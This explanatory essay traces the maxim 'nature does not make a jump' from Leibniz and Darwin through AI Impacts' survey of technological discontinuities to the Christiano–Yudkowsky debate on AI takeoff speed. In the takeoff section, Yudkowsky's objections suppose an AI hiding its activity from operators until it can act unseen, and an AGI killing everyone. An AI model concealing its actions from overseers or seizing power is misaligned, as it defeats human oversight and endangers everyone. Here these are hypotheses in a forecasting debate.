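# "Natura non facit saltum": the continuity maxim and the debate over sudden jumps in AI

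## The maxim from Leibniz to punctuated equilibrium

*Natura non facit saltum*, Latin for "nature does not make a jump", is an old maxim of natural philosophy that expresses the expectation that large changes happen through small ones. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz built a principle of physics on it, Carl Linnaeus used it in botany, and Charles Darwin used it in his argument for natural selection. People who forecast artificial intelligence now disagree about a similar expectation. They disagree about whether AI will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, through many modest advances or a few abrupt ones. They also disagree about whether takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, will be gradual or abrupt. The reasoning is similar, but the AI arguments do not necessarily descend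 from the older ones.

The saying is older than all its famous users. A contributor to Stack Exchange (2020) traced the idea to Aristotle, who wrote that nature proceeds little by little from lifeless things to animals. The contributor found the Latin wording in a French pamphlet of 1613 about the supposed bones of a giant. The pamphlet's author already called it an axiom.

Writers have meant at least three different things by the maxim. Leibniz meant continuity, in which a quantity moving from one level to another passes through every value in between. The change can happen at any speed, so even the pressure in an explosion rises continuously. Linnaeus meant an arrangement of plants with no gaps between neighbouring kinds. Darwin used the maxim to rule out large single steps in the descent of one species from another. A person can hold any of these views without the others. For example,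 a stack of coins grows by small steps, but not continuously, because it skips every height between one coin and two.

### Leibniz's test for laws of nature

Leibniz set out the principle in a letter of July 1687 answering the French philosopher Nicolas Malebranche, who had proposed some laws of motion. In *The Shorter Leibniz Texts*, Leibniz states that if the difference between two cases can shrink below any given amount, the difference between their outcomes must do so too. Grant (1994), in *Leibniz and the Spell of the Continuous*, notes that this is close to the modern definition of a continuous function, in which y changes by as little as one likes if x changes by little enough. Mathematicians did not state that definition rigorously until the nineteenth century.

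The rule was useful because it could expose a bad theory before anyone argued over its details. Leibniz applied it to René Descartes' rules of collision. In the first two rules, bodies B and C meet head-on, each moving at speed v. Under the first rule, the bodies are equal and both rebound at v. Under the second, B is larger, even if only slightly, and C rebounds at v while B carries on at v. If B's original direction is positive, an imperceptible difference in size makes its final velocity jump from −v to +v.

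Leibniz argued that the slightly heavier B should rebound a little less and C a little more. Conservation of momentum and energy gives this result for perfectly elastic bodies. If r is the mass of B divided by the mass of C, then B ends with velocity v(r − 3)/(r + 1) and C with v(3r − 1)/(r + 1).

| Mass of B relative to C | B afterwards, by Descartes' rules | B afterwards, elastic collision | C afterwards, elastic collision |
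|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −v | −v | +v |
| 1.01 | +v | −0.99v | +1.01v |
| 2 | +v | −0.33v | +1.67v |
| 3 | +v | 0 | +2v |
| 10 | +v | +0.64v | +2.64v |

*Leibniz' Letter on his Law of Continuity* (Shores, 2008) quotes a 1692 passage in which Leibniz returned to the example. If B is at first heavy enough to keep moving forward after the collision, and is then made gradually lighter, its advance must shrink until, at a certain ratio, it comes to rest. As B gets lighter still, it must rebound more and more. Leibniz did not give the ratio there, but the formula puts it at three to one.

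This argument needed no experiment, and it succeeded because elastic collisions do behave continuously. But Leibniz had no independent proof that everything else does. In a 1703 letter he conceded that geometry alone does not require the world to obey the law, and he based it on God's wisdom in choosing the best order. In Grant's reading, Leibniz came to assume continuity in advance and used it to test other conclusions. Grant also notes that awkward cases are easy to find in mathematics. For example, every term of the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on is positive, but the limit is 0.

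Leibniz allowed for an apparent exception in composite things, where a small change can have a great effect, as when a spark falls into a mass of gunpowder and overturns a city. He answered that the same general principles explain the explosion, and that nothing similar could happen among simple things. This preserves the principle by narrowing it. Temperature and pressure inside the powder still rise through every intermediate value, though quickly. But someone who has seen a slightly weaker spark do nothing can't use continuity to predict the explosion. Most things that people want to forecast are composite, and the contrast between smooth causes and abrupt effects comes up again in Paul Christiano's case for gradual AI progress and Eliezer Yudkowsky's objections to it.

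### Kinds without gaps

Leibniz also applied continuity to living things. Grant describes Leibniz's analogy with geometry, in which an ellipse changes through a continuous range of ellipses into a parabola as one focus moves off to infinity. Plants and animals might look as different as those two curves and still belong to one series, and Leibniz expected naturalists to find the missing members.

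Naturalists already had a version of this idea. The English botanist John Ray wrote in 1682 that nature passes from extreme to extreme only through a mean, and always produces species intermediate between higher and lower types. Linnaeus printed the maxim in *Philosophia Botanica* (1751), and compared kinds of plant to countries on a map, which have borders but no empty land between them. Evolving Thoughts' *Nature makes no leaps* (2008) stresses that neither Ray nor Linnaeus was describing a process in time.

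The botanical claim did not hold up. Linnaeus came to suspect that some species had arisen after the Creation, perhaps one yarrow from another, and eventually crossed the maxim out of his copy of the book. Later botanists kept the idea of a map of plant relationships but found large empty regions on it. The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck reinterpreted the gapless series as organisms turning into other organisms over time, and Darwin's generation inherited this version.

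### Why Darwin needed small steps

*On the Origin of Species* (1859) uses the maxim both as an observation and as a consequence of natural selection. Darwin was struck by how rarely an organ is found with no known transitional grades leading to it. If a creator had made each species separately, nothing would have prevented a leap from one structure to another. Natural selection explains the graded steps because it can act only on slight, successive variations.

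Natural selection builds complex organs in small steps because it has no foresight. Individuals that do slightly better where they live leave more offspring, and the next round of variation starts from those offspring. An eye needs a lens, a light-sensitive layer and nerves that suit each other. A single chance variation that produced all of them, correctly matched, would be an enormous coincidence, and if such coincidences were common, they, rather than selection, would explain the eye. If the same change is spread over thousands of variations, each of some use, selection can accumulate them. This explanation requires that a workable intermediate existed at every stage.

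Darwin kept the maxim for descent, but his view did not require living species to shade into one another. He thought them "tolerably well-defined objects" because most of the intermediate forms had died out.

Thomas Henry Huxley, the zoologist who became Darwin's best-known defender, finished *On the Origin of Species* two days before it went on sale. In the letter *From T. H. Huxley 23 November 1859*, he accepted the book's main principles but raised two objections. He thought Darwin had taken on "an unnecessary difficulty" by adopting the maxim so unreservedly, because he believed nature does make small jumps. He also found it unclear from the book why variation should occur at all. These objections are connected because, without an account of where variations come from, nobody could say how big they were, and Darwin had relied on their being slight more than common descent required.

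### The saltationists and Fisher's reply

By the 1890s many biologists had gone further than Huxley and favoured saltation, a large evolutionary change in a single generation. In 1894 the English biologist William Bateson published a long catalogue of variations that appear without intermediates. In 1901 the Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries reported that distinct new forms of evening primrose appeared suddenly and then bred true. He called these forms mutations, a word that then meant a much larger change than it does now, and concluded that new species need no long period of selection.

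Genetics at first seemed to favour this view, since Gregor Mendel's hereditary factors are discrete, meaning a plant either has a given variant or lacks it. But many discrete factors together can produce variation that looks continuous. The Swedish geneticist Herman Nilsson-Ehle showed in 1908 that several factors together control grain colour in wheat. Ten such factors, each with three possible combinations, give 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, possible types. In America William Castle bred hooded rats for larger or smaller dark stripes, and within five generations had pushed the pattern far outside its original range, which de Vries's theory said selection could not do. In 1918 Hermann Muller explained that rare exchanges between chromosomes had brought out traits the primroses had carried all along.

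These results showed that small steps were available. In *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), the British statistician Ronald Fisher gave a general argument for why they should also be the useful ones. Fisher represented an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each of n traits, at some distance z from the best combination of traits. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction, and it helps if it brings the organism nearer to that optimum.

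By the law of cosines, a mutation helps when the cosine of the angle between its direction and the direction of the optimum is greater than r/(2z), where r is the size of the mutation and z is the distance to the optimum. When the number of traits, n, is large, nearly all directions are close to perpendicular to any given one, so the cosine clusters around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The chance that a mutation helps is then about 1 − Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and x = r√n/(2z). So x increases with the size of the mutation and the number of traits, and decreases with the distance to the optimum.

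In Fisher's model, a very small mutation has nearly an even chance of helping, but larger ones are much less likely to help. For an organism with 100 traits, a mutation whose size is 2% of the distance to the optimum has a 46% chance of helping. At 20% of the distance the chance is 16%, and at 60% it is only 0.1%. Even a mutation that falls well short of the full distance is nearly always harmful, because it disturbs too many other traits. Fisher compared this to adjusting a microscope that is slightly out of focus, where a tiny random turn of the controls may well sharpen the image but a large one almost never will.

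Half a century later the Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura pointed out that this ignores chance, which often removes a helpful mutation because it starts in only one individual. A mutation that raises fitness by 1% has only about a 2% chance of spreading through a large population, and that chance shrinks in proportion to the advantage. Very small helpful mutations are common, but most are therefore lost. If the advantage grows in proportion to the size of the mutation, the contribution to evolution is proportional to x(1 − Φ(x)), which is greatest near x = 0.75. In the example with 100 traits, this is a move of about 15% of the distance. Huxley's "small jumps" seems a fair description. The model also assumes that a mutation disturbs every trait at once, and a mutation that affects only a few traits can be larger and still be helpful.

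Some species also arise in a single step. In polyploidy, an organism inherits one or more extra complete sets of chromosomes. A polyploid plant often cannot produce fertile offspring with its parent species, so it can found a separate species in one generation. Polyploidy is common in plants and occurs in some animals. It refutes the maxim as a universal law about species, but it weakens Darwin's reasoning about eyes much less, because copying a genome does not add a new organ adapted to its function.

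### Punctuated equilibrium

In 1972 the American palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould challenged a different assumption. They thought their colleagues expected fossils to show one species turning slowly and steadily into the next, and blamed gaps in the rock when the fossils did not. Under their alternative, punctuated equilibrium, species change little for most of their existence, a condition called stasis. Most change in form happens around speciation, when one lineage splits into two, typically in a small population cut off from the rest. If the new species later spreads, it appears in the fossil record looking fully formed.

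The splitting may take thousands or tens of thousands of years. That is short compared with a species' lifetime of several million years, and often too short for layers of sediment to record, but it is ample time for ordinary selection. A shell that doubled in length over 50,000 yearly generations would grow by an average of only about 0.0014% per generation. The theory therefore challenges the idea that evolution proceeds at a constant rate much more than the idea that it proceeds by small steps. Gradualism, the view that large changes are built up from many small ones, has never required a constant rate.

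Rieppel (1987), in *Punctuational thinking at odds with LEIBNIZ*, agrees that continuity, not a uniform rate, defines Darwin's gradualism, but still finds it incompatible with punctuational thinking, which he takes to emphasise breaks and randomness. That objection would hold against real saltation, but it has little force against a theory in which populations change generation by generation, quickly at some times and hardly at all at others. Rieppel also regards continuity as an assumption of method, which gaps in the fossil record cannot refute. This is more troubling for anyone who wants to forecast with the maxim, because an assumption compatible with any gap does not predict how large the next observed change will be.

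For years the fossil evidence settled little, because palaeontologists interpreted the same sequences in opposite ways. Hunt (2007), in *The relative importance of directional change, random walks, and stasis*, replaced verbal judgements with statistical models. Each model describes how a trait's average changes from one sample to the next. Under directional change the average tends to move one way, under a random walk it is equally likely to move either way, and under stasis it fluctuates around a fixed value. Hunt fitted all three models to each sequence, with a penalty for extra parameters. Hunt's *Evolutionary Patterns in Fossil Lineages* reports that, across 251 sequences from 53 lineages, directional change fitted best in 5%, random walks in 49% and stasis in 46%.

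The steady trend that Eldredge and Gould attacked is therefore rare, and stasis is common but not the rule. Larger surveys have since found much the same. In 2015, Hunt and two colleagues found uniform stasis in 38% of 709 sequences and sustained trends in 9%. The figures were 34% and 12% in Kjetil Voje's 2016 survey of 450 sequences.

One of Hunt's examples is a change that would have looked like a sudden jump if the fossils had been sampled more coarsely. About 5,000 fossil stickleback fish came from an ancient lake bed whose yearly layers could be counted, which allowed a resolution of 250 years. Over time, the fish lost much of their armour. A model of selection towards a new optimum fitted far better than one of random drift, and it implied weak selection, with fitness differences of at most about 1 to 5%.

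Hunt's survey follows single lineages, so it offers little evidence on whether change is concentrated where lineages split. Douglas, Bouckaert and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Evolution is coupled with branching across many granularities of life*. In their model, the change along each branch of an evolutionary tree is the sum of gradual change, which grows with time, and a time-independent burst at the split. The method estimates whether the data justify including the bursts. On simulated data with 500 sites, it picked the right model in 150 of 200 cases, and the result was inconclusive in the other 50.

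Of 11 standard sets of real genetic sequences, five supported bursts, three provided evidence against them and three were unclear. Bursts accounted for 27% of the change in one ancient family of proteins, 24% in the vocabulary of Indo-European languages and 99% in the bodily traits of cephalopods, the group that includes squid and octopuses. For cephalopods, the model attributed changes in about seven of 153 traits to each split, and in fewer than two to gradual change over 500 million years.

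The cephalopod number deserves some caution because it depends on an estimated 111 splits that left no sampled descendants. Douglas and colleagues themselves regard the large burst on the nautilus line as a false positive. Traits that change together, such as the presence of a shell and its shape, may also exaggerate the bursts. "Instantaneous" in such a model means short compared with the branches of the tree, which here can span millions of years. The result is good evidence that this group evolved at a very uneven rate, but not that new forms appeared in a single generation.

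Specialists still disagree about whether punctuated equilibrium holds in general. Lieberman reviews studies from 2008 to 2023 and finds that the vast majority strongly confirm it. *General statistical model shows that macroevolutionary patterns and processes are consistent with Darwinian gradualism* concludes the opposite from a study of mammals. Part of the disagreement may be about what a punctuated pattern implies. *Trophic ecology outweighed intrinsic constraints in shaping skull evolution* finds that change in early relatives of mammals was concentrated near the points where lineages split. But it notes that ordinary selection would also produce this pattern, by pulling new species apart and then holding each one near its optimum.

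The term "punctuated equilibrium" is now used far beyond the study of fossils. *Approaches to Macroevolution* criticizes the term's use as a blanket label for any sudden change, in fields as remote as education policy. *Contrasting modes of cultural evolution*, a study of weaving and the Kra-Dai languages of Asia, applies it to looms, programming languages and the sizes of seagoing ships, and cites AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, for data on the ships. Whether ships grew by jumps depends on how large a departure from the earlier trend counts as a jump.

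## AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps in past technology

In December 2014 AI Impacts published *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress*, a list of single advances that had put a technology far ahead of its earlier trend. The group wanted a starting point for the dispute about AI. If such advances are common, forecasters should take seriously the chance of a jump in AI on the way to human-level ability, but if they are rare, anyone who expects one needs an argument specific to AI. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) adds that large jumps matter in practice because they would be more likely to surprise people and shift power between them, and because extending present trends would be a poor way to predict them.

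AI Impacts measures jumps in years. A researcher extrapolates the past trend, works out how long it would have taken to reach the new level, and subtracts the time that actually passed. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a quantity that has been growing by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new development that takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the development is 95 years ahead of trend. Anything more than ten years ahead counts as a discontinuity, and anything more than 100 years ahead counts as a large one. A discontinuity is "robust" if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a plain departure from it.

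Measuring jumps in years of progress allows comparisons between ships and superconductors, but the number of years depends on the curve assumed for the earlier trend. AI Impacts assumes that a trend grows either by a fixed amount each year (linear) or by a fixed percentage (exponential), unless the data very clearly follow another pattern. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, uses the George Washington Bridge as an example. Between 1826 and 1929, the record span for a suspension bridge grew from 176 to 564 metres, or about 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the new bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, which is over 130 years of progress at that rate. If the trend is treated as exponential instead, the jump is only a little over 50 years and no longer counts as large.

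### Nuclear weapons as a measured jump

An explosive's power is usually measured by the mass of TNT needed to do the same work as one unit mass of the explosive. Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that explosives went from about 0.5 to 2 on this scale over roughly a thousand years, and that an early nuclear weapon then reached about 4,500.

If the earlier trend was exponential, explosives had been quadrupling in effectiveness every thousand years. Going from 2 to 4,500 is a 2,250-fold increase, and log 2,250 / log 4 is about 5.6, so the jump equals about 5,600 years of progress at that rate. If the trend was linear, explosives had gained 1.5 points in a thousand years, and gaining another 4,498 would take about 3 million years.

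AI Impacts' own estimate, in *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, is about 7,000 years on an exponential trend. Much of the difference from 5,600 is due to rounding. The data run from about the year 800 to 1942, and using 1,142 years instead of "a thousand years" raises 5,600 to 6,400. AI Impacts gives a figure of over 3,000 years for a linear trend, or for an exponential one that leaves out early gunpowder. That is correct, but the linear figure is in the millions. The jump is enormous on all these trends, so it was clearly a large discontinuity, though its exact size is uncertain.

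The jump disappears, however, in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,000 a ton in 1920. The first nine nuclear bombs cost roughly $17,000 to produce for each ton of TNT they could replace, or $111,000 with development included. These prices are rough, and the TNT figure excludes the other parts of a conventional bomb. Still, there is no sign in them that early nuclear weapons delivered more explosive power per dollar.

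AI Impacts attributes the jump in power mainly to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. Grace noted in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015) that this gap is separate from the nuclear chain reaction that Yudkowsky uses as an analogy for AI.

### The 2020 results

By April 2020, AI Impacts had examined 38 trends, or 37 according to the opening of Grace's summary. Ten events had produced large robust discontinuities.

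| Event | Date | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
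| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per unit of mass | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
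| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Warmest temperature at which a material loses all electrical resistance | 140 |

Five more events produced robust discontinuities of ten to 100 years. Another 48 were at least ten years ahead of the best-guess trend, but the earlier data were too noisy, sparse or irregular to make that very surprising.

AI Impacts found at least one large robust discontinuity in 32% of the trends. On average, such jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress and occurred at a rate of about 0.1% a year. At that rate, a trend has about a 2% chance of a large jump in any 20-year period. This figure is probably more useful to a forecaster than the 32%, because some of the trends cover thousands of years.

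The 32% is also too high for an ordinary technology, because the researchers searched for jumps. They gathered about 90 suggestions from acquaintances, questions posted online and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs. Hsu reported in *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* that they offered the public $50 to $500 for good examples. They then favoured metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump. AI Impacts therefore treats the figure as something like an upper bound on how often trends in general contain jumps. It is not a strict bound, because the group followed some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps. The yearly rate comes from the same selected trends and has the same bias.

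Jumps were much more common in trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun. These 16 trends had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each, including the less clear ones, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The three trends closest to overall value for money had none, though they were also the hardest to measure.

This has a plausible economic explanation. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets pass 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but the guns would also be far more expensive, so buyers would see no comparable jump in value for money. The argument assumes that people know about the gain in advance. With nuclear weapons,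 they mostly did not. According to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, even physicists generally thought such weapons impossible a few years before their use. It may therefore be partly luck that their cost per ton was close to that of TNT.

### How a jump comes about

The 1919 flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about 80 years. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a jump. But it could fly only hundreds of feet, and a non-stop crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles.

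Over the next 16 years aeroplanes improved in speed and range, but the gains in speed did not affect the Atlantic record. Then John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in about 16 hours in a modified bomber, at around four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts puts this 351 years ahead of the earlier trend. As with the gunpowder in Leibniz's example, gradual changes in the underlying quantities produced a sudden change in the result. Grace points out that the missile of 1957 followed the same pattern and that a careful observer might have predicted it. An unpowered projectile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first rocket with enough range was bound to break the speed record by a huge margin.

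The *Great Eastern* is a stranger case, a ship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier one. The British engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed it for the route to the Far East, which never had enough traffic to fill it, and it lost money for years. Its iron structure was innovative, but part of the explanation for its size seems to be that Brunel wanted to build it and found the money.

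No complete record of the largest ships exists for the period, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compares the *Great Eastern* with the largest ships of the Royal Navy. On an exponential trend, it was 416 years ahead by cargo capacity and 407 by weight. But the navy's ships better fit a hyperbola, a curve that steepens until it reaches infinity at a finite date. For cargo capacity that date is about 1869, so a ship launched in 1858 could be at most 11 years early, however large it was. By weight the figure is 13 years. The hyperbola also removes all 17 smaller jumps that AI Impacts had measured in the navy's own ships.

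A curve that describes the past this well can still be useless for prediction. This one implied that ships would become infinitely large in 1869, but no one built a longer ship than the *Great Eastern* until 1899. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere measured the discontinuity by how long that record stood, which was 41 years. The same study compares record times for travelling round the world. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of trend measured by hours saved, and 27.5 years ahead measured by the proportion of time saved.

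### Jumps and changes of pace

Progress often sped up after a jump. Grace counted 15 trends with a relatively sharp change in the rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the temperature record for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace suggested that anyone who sees a discontinuity should expect more fast progress to follow, but described this as a quick observation that needed checking.

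Part of the link probably comes from the method. Suppose a quantity that has grown by one unit a year begins to grow by 30. A record set one year later contains 30 years of progress at the old rate, so it counts as a 29-year discontinuity, even though only the growth rate has changed. AI Impacts generally waits for a third data point before it recognises a faster trend, so the first points on a steeper line can easily count as jumps. This doesn't explain the telegraph or the atomic bomb, but some of the smaller discontinuities may be changes in growth rate.

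### How common are jumps?

When AI Impacts wrote its earlier page about AGI, it had verified only about five discontinuities of more than ten years, and it described an "extremely low base rate for all technologies". In 2020 Grace wrote that discontinuities were "more common than I thought previously", though still not very common. Grace had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as evidence that few existed, but the team then came across many in places where it was not particularly looking. More systematic calculations also revealed departures from trend that nobody would notice by eye.

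In *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020), Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that other people had made for other purposes. Sempere read about each one and judged whether it had ever made a jump. Nineteen had, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the 50 technologies, or 24%, had jumps that seemed big. Sempere guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives four in 50, rounded up to about 10%. With roughly a 1% chance per year for a technology that does jump, the overall rate is again about 0.1% a year. The agreement with AI Impacts is encouraging but not strong confirmation, because the one-third was a guess and one person made all the judgements.

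A member of the AI Impacts team replied that many of the 50 entries were broad fields, such as robotics. A field contains many technologies and counts as having a jump if any one of them does, so the rate for a single technology should be lower. But AI is itself a broad field, and for it Sempere raised the estimate to a 30% chance of a large robust discontinuity, at perhaps 2% a year if one ever happens. He admitted that the adjustment was not principled.

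The survey contains little direct evidence about AI. It covers only two AI trends, which Grace acknowledged aren't very many. The ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 had no discontinuity of more than ten years, and were so smooth that a point four years ahead of trend stood out. In an image-labelling competition, AlexNet, a neural network that made an important advance in 2012, was only a few years ahead of earlier entries. The competition had started in 2010, so there was little earlier trend to compare it with.

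Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes a discontinuity very hard to achieve in a field that is already moving fast. In the discussion below Sempere's post, one commenter imagined a secret American AI project costing $1 trillion at a time when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. That is a 10,000-fold leap, but the computing power used in AI was growing so quickly that the commenter estimated the project would be slightly less than four years ahead of trend. On the same trend, a ten-year discontinuity would require a leap of more than 10 billion times. AI could therefore change very abruptly by most people's standards without producing a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense.

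Another commenter there objected to the whole exercise, arguing that with enough hindsight and enough variables to choose from, a researcher can make almost any development look continuous, which makes the label uninformative. Progress in large ships, for example, was hardly continuous for the Aztecs. Sempere answered that the survey had still found 12 big jumps in 50 technologies, so it had plainly not made everything look continuous. That is a fair defence of the count, but the objection remains serious for forecasting, because forecasters must choose the metric and the period before they know the result. Someone in 1915 might have foreseen the record of 1919 by plotting the speed and range of aeroplanes, but a plot of Atlantic crossing times would have included only ships.

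## Christiano's case for gradual AI progress and Yudkowsky's objections

Forecasters can avoid some of the trouble with hindsight by choosing their measure in advance. In a 2018 essay on takeoff, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, chose the output of the world economy. He was joining a dispute that dated from 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson argued online that AI would transform the world over decades, through many separate inventions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought the change might take anything from a few hours to a few years.

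### A slightly worse AI comes first

Christiano argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that affects economic growth and military power almost as much. If so, AI will have transformed the world before AGI arrives. Christiano thought that most past technology fitted this pattern, and named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

Unlike natural selection, a company with patient investors can work towards something that is useless until complete. Christiano still expects companies to build useful intermediate systems, because they would be profitable. He argues that if someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half as much to train a less capable one that could still transform the world.

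Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. At its current growth rate of roughly 3% a year, world output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano also expects output to double over eight years (9% a year) before it doubles over two (41%).

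AI Impacts looked for past breaks in this pattern and found two, both between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, around when farming began. The figures for that period are based on population estimates and an assumption that output per person barely changed. Christiano expects better figures to show more gradual growth.

Christiano's takeoff is slow only compared with Yudkowsky's. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries and "moderate" for one lasting months or years, so Christiano's is probably moderate in Bostrom's terms. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* notes that it is much faster than any mainstream view. Christiano expects only years between AI that could raise growth to about 50% a year and AI that could raise it to 100%. The researcher Tom Davidson later modelled takeoff and got a similar pace. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson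 On Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

Christiano also thinks he could well be wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts his probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three. In his own comments, Christiano gave about 30% for a fast takeoff and 10 to 20% for the more extreme kind of world Yudkowsky imagines.

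### Does 95% of the technology give 95% of the impact?

In September 2021, after commenting on the essay section by section, Yudkowsky debated it with Christiano in writing (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky accepted that precursors would exist, just as the first nuclear reactor could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did. But he denied that they would have a comparable effect. A precursor might contain 19 of the 20 necessary ideas but have less than 95% of the later system's ability, and 95% of the ability might not bring 95% of the impact. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency used nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat top Go professionals, added little to existing AI techniques, yet in Yudkowsky's view it broke the trend in Go.

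Thresholds can also come from outside the technology. An AI that can hide only 95% of its activity from its operators has reason to wait until it can hide all of it before acting. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval still takes years. Yudkowsky therefore expects regulation and slow adoption to limit early AI's effect on economic growth. In his main scenario, an AGI kills everyone while growth is still near 5% a year, so the four-year doubling never happens.

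Christiano's main reply was that big jumps happen where few people have been working, because the easy improvements are still available. In Go, he said, the jump came when a large laboratory entered a field of individual programmers, and it amounted to only a few years of progress. He expected companies to be investing perhaps trillions of dollars in AI by the time it is close to transforming the world. In a follow-up discussion with Yudkowsky, he added that small ideas rarely have big effects without a lot of further work. He also said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total AI research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

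Yudkowsky answered that heavy spending on a field may miss the part of it that matters. The Wright brothers' aeroplane accounted for a tiny share of all spending on transport. *Foom and Doom 1*, a later defence of fast takeoff, concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rather rare where the potential profits are extreme. It lists wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions as exceptions.

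Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, had already argued in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* (2018) that each system may improve along a fairly smooth curve, but some new systems will start on a much steeper one. His example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo. Its learning curve had no massive jumps, but DeepMind had taken AlphaGo's design apart and rebuilt it, not just trained it for longer. Grace replied that she was usually asking whether one system was much better than the one before, whatever happened during training. Christiano later answered that a new approach usually starts out worse than the established one, and that in a large field people notice it and invest in it well before it overtakes the established one.

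Yudkowsky's examples show that Christiano's second premise is not a general law. Christiano only needs it to hold usually, where a lot of money is at stake, and the low rate of large jumps that AI Impacts found gives that some support. But he has to assume that the research leading to AGI will be in the crowded part of the field, which is hard to check in advance. Whether it is depends largely on where one draws the field's boundaries, so if a small group succeeds, someone can always say afterwards that it was alone in its own specialty.

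### Thresholds in self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain helps produce the next, could cause very abrupt change even if the underlying technology advances smoothly. Christiano argued in his essay that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky objected that feedback loops don't work this way, and compared them to a nuclear chain reaction. A chain reaction's multiplication factor is the average number of fissions that each fission causes in the next generation. The table shows a reaction that starts at a level of 1.

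| Multiplication factor | After 100 generations | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 1.001 | 1.11 | 2.7 | 22,000 |

A tiny difference in the multiplication factor can determine whether a chain reaction dies out or explodes. Even so, the result after any fixed number of generations depends continuously on the factor, which is consistent with Leibniz's principle of continuity. The difference becomes dramatic so quickly in a bomb or a reactor because fission generations are extremely short. If one round of AI research took a month, 10,000 rounds would take more than 800 years.

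Yudkowsky, however, doesn't expect AI to progress at a human pace. In an earlier paper that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he imagined minds running a million times as fast as ours, which could do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. It would be odd to expect them to take a year and a half to develop the next generation of computer chips just because human engineers did.

Christiano accepted that growth would speed up, but replied that AI will join a process that human researchers are already running. If AI's contribution rises smoothly, it will overtake theirs when the two are about equally fast. The existing pace is one doubling about every year, and he saw no reason why AI should overtake people only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds. So he expected AI research to double in speed in roughly a year, then perhaps in six months, then in three. Those intervals add up to 21 months, and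 if they kept halving forever, they would total 24. Like the curve that implied infinitely large ships in 1869, this trend must fail at some point, but AI could improve a great deal before it does.

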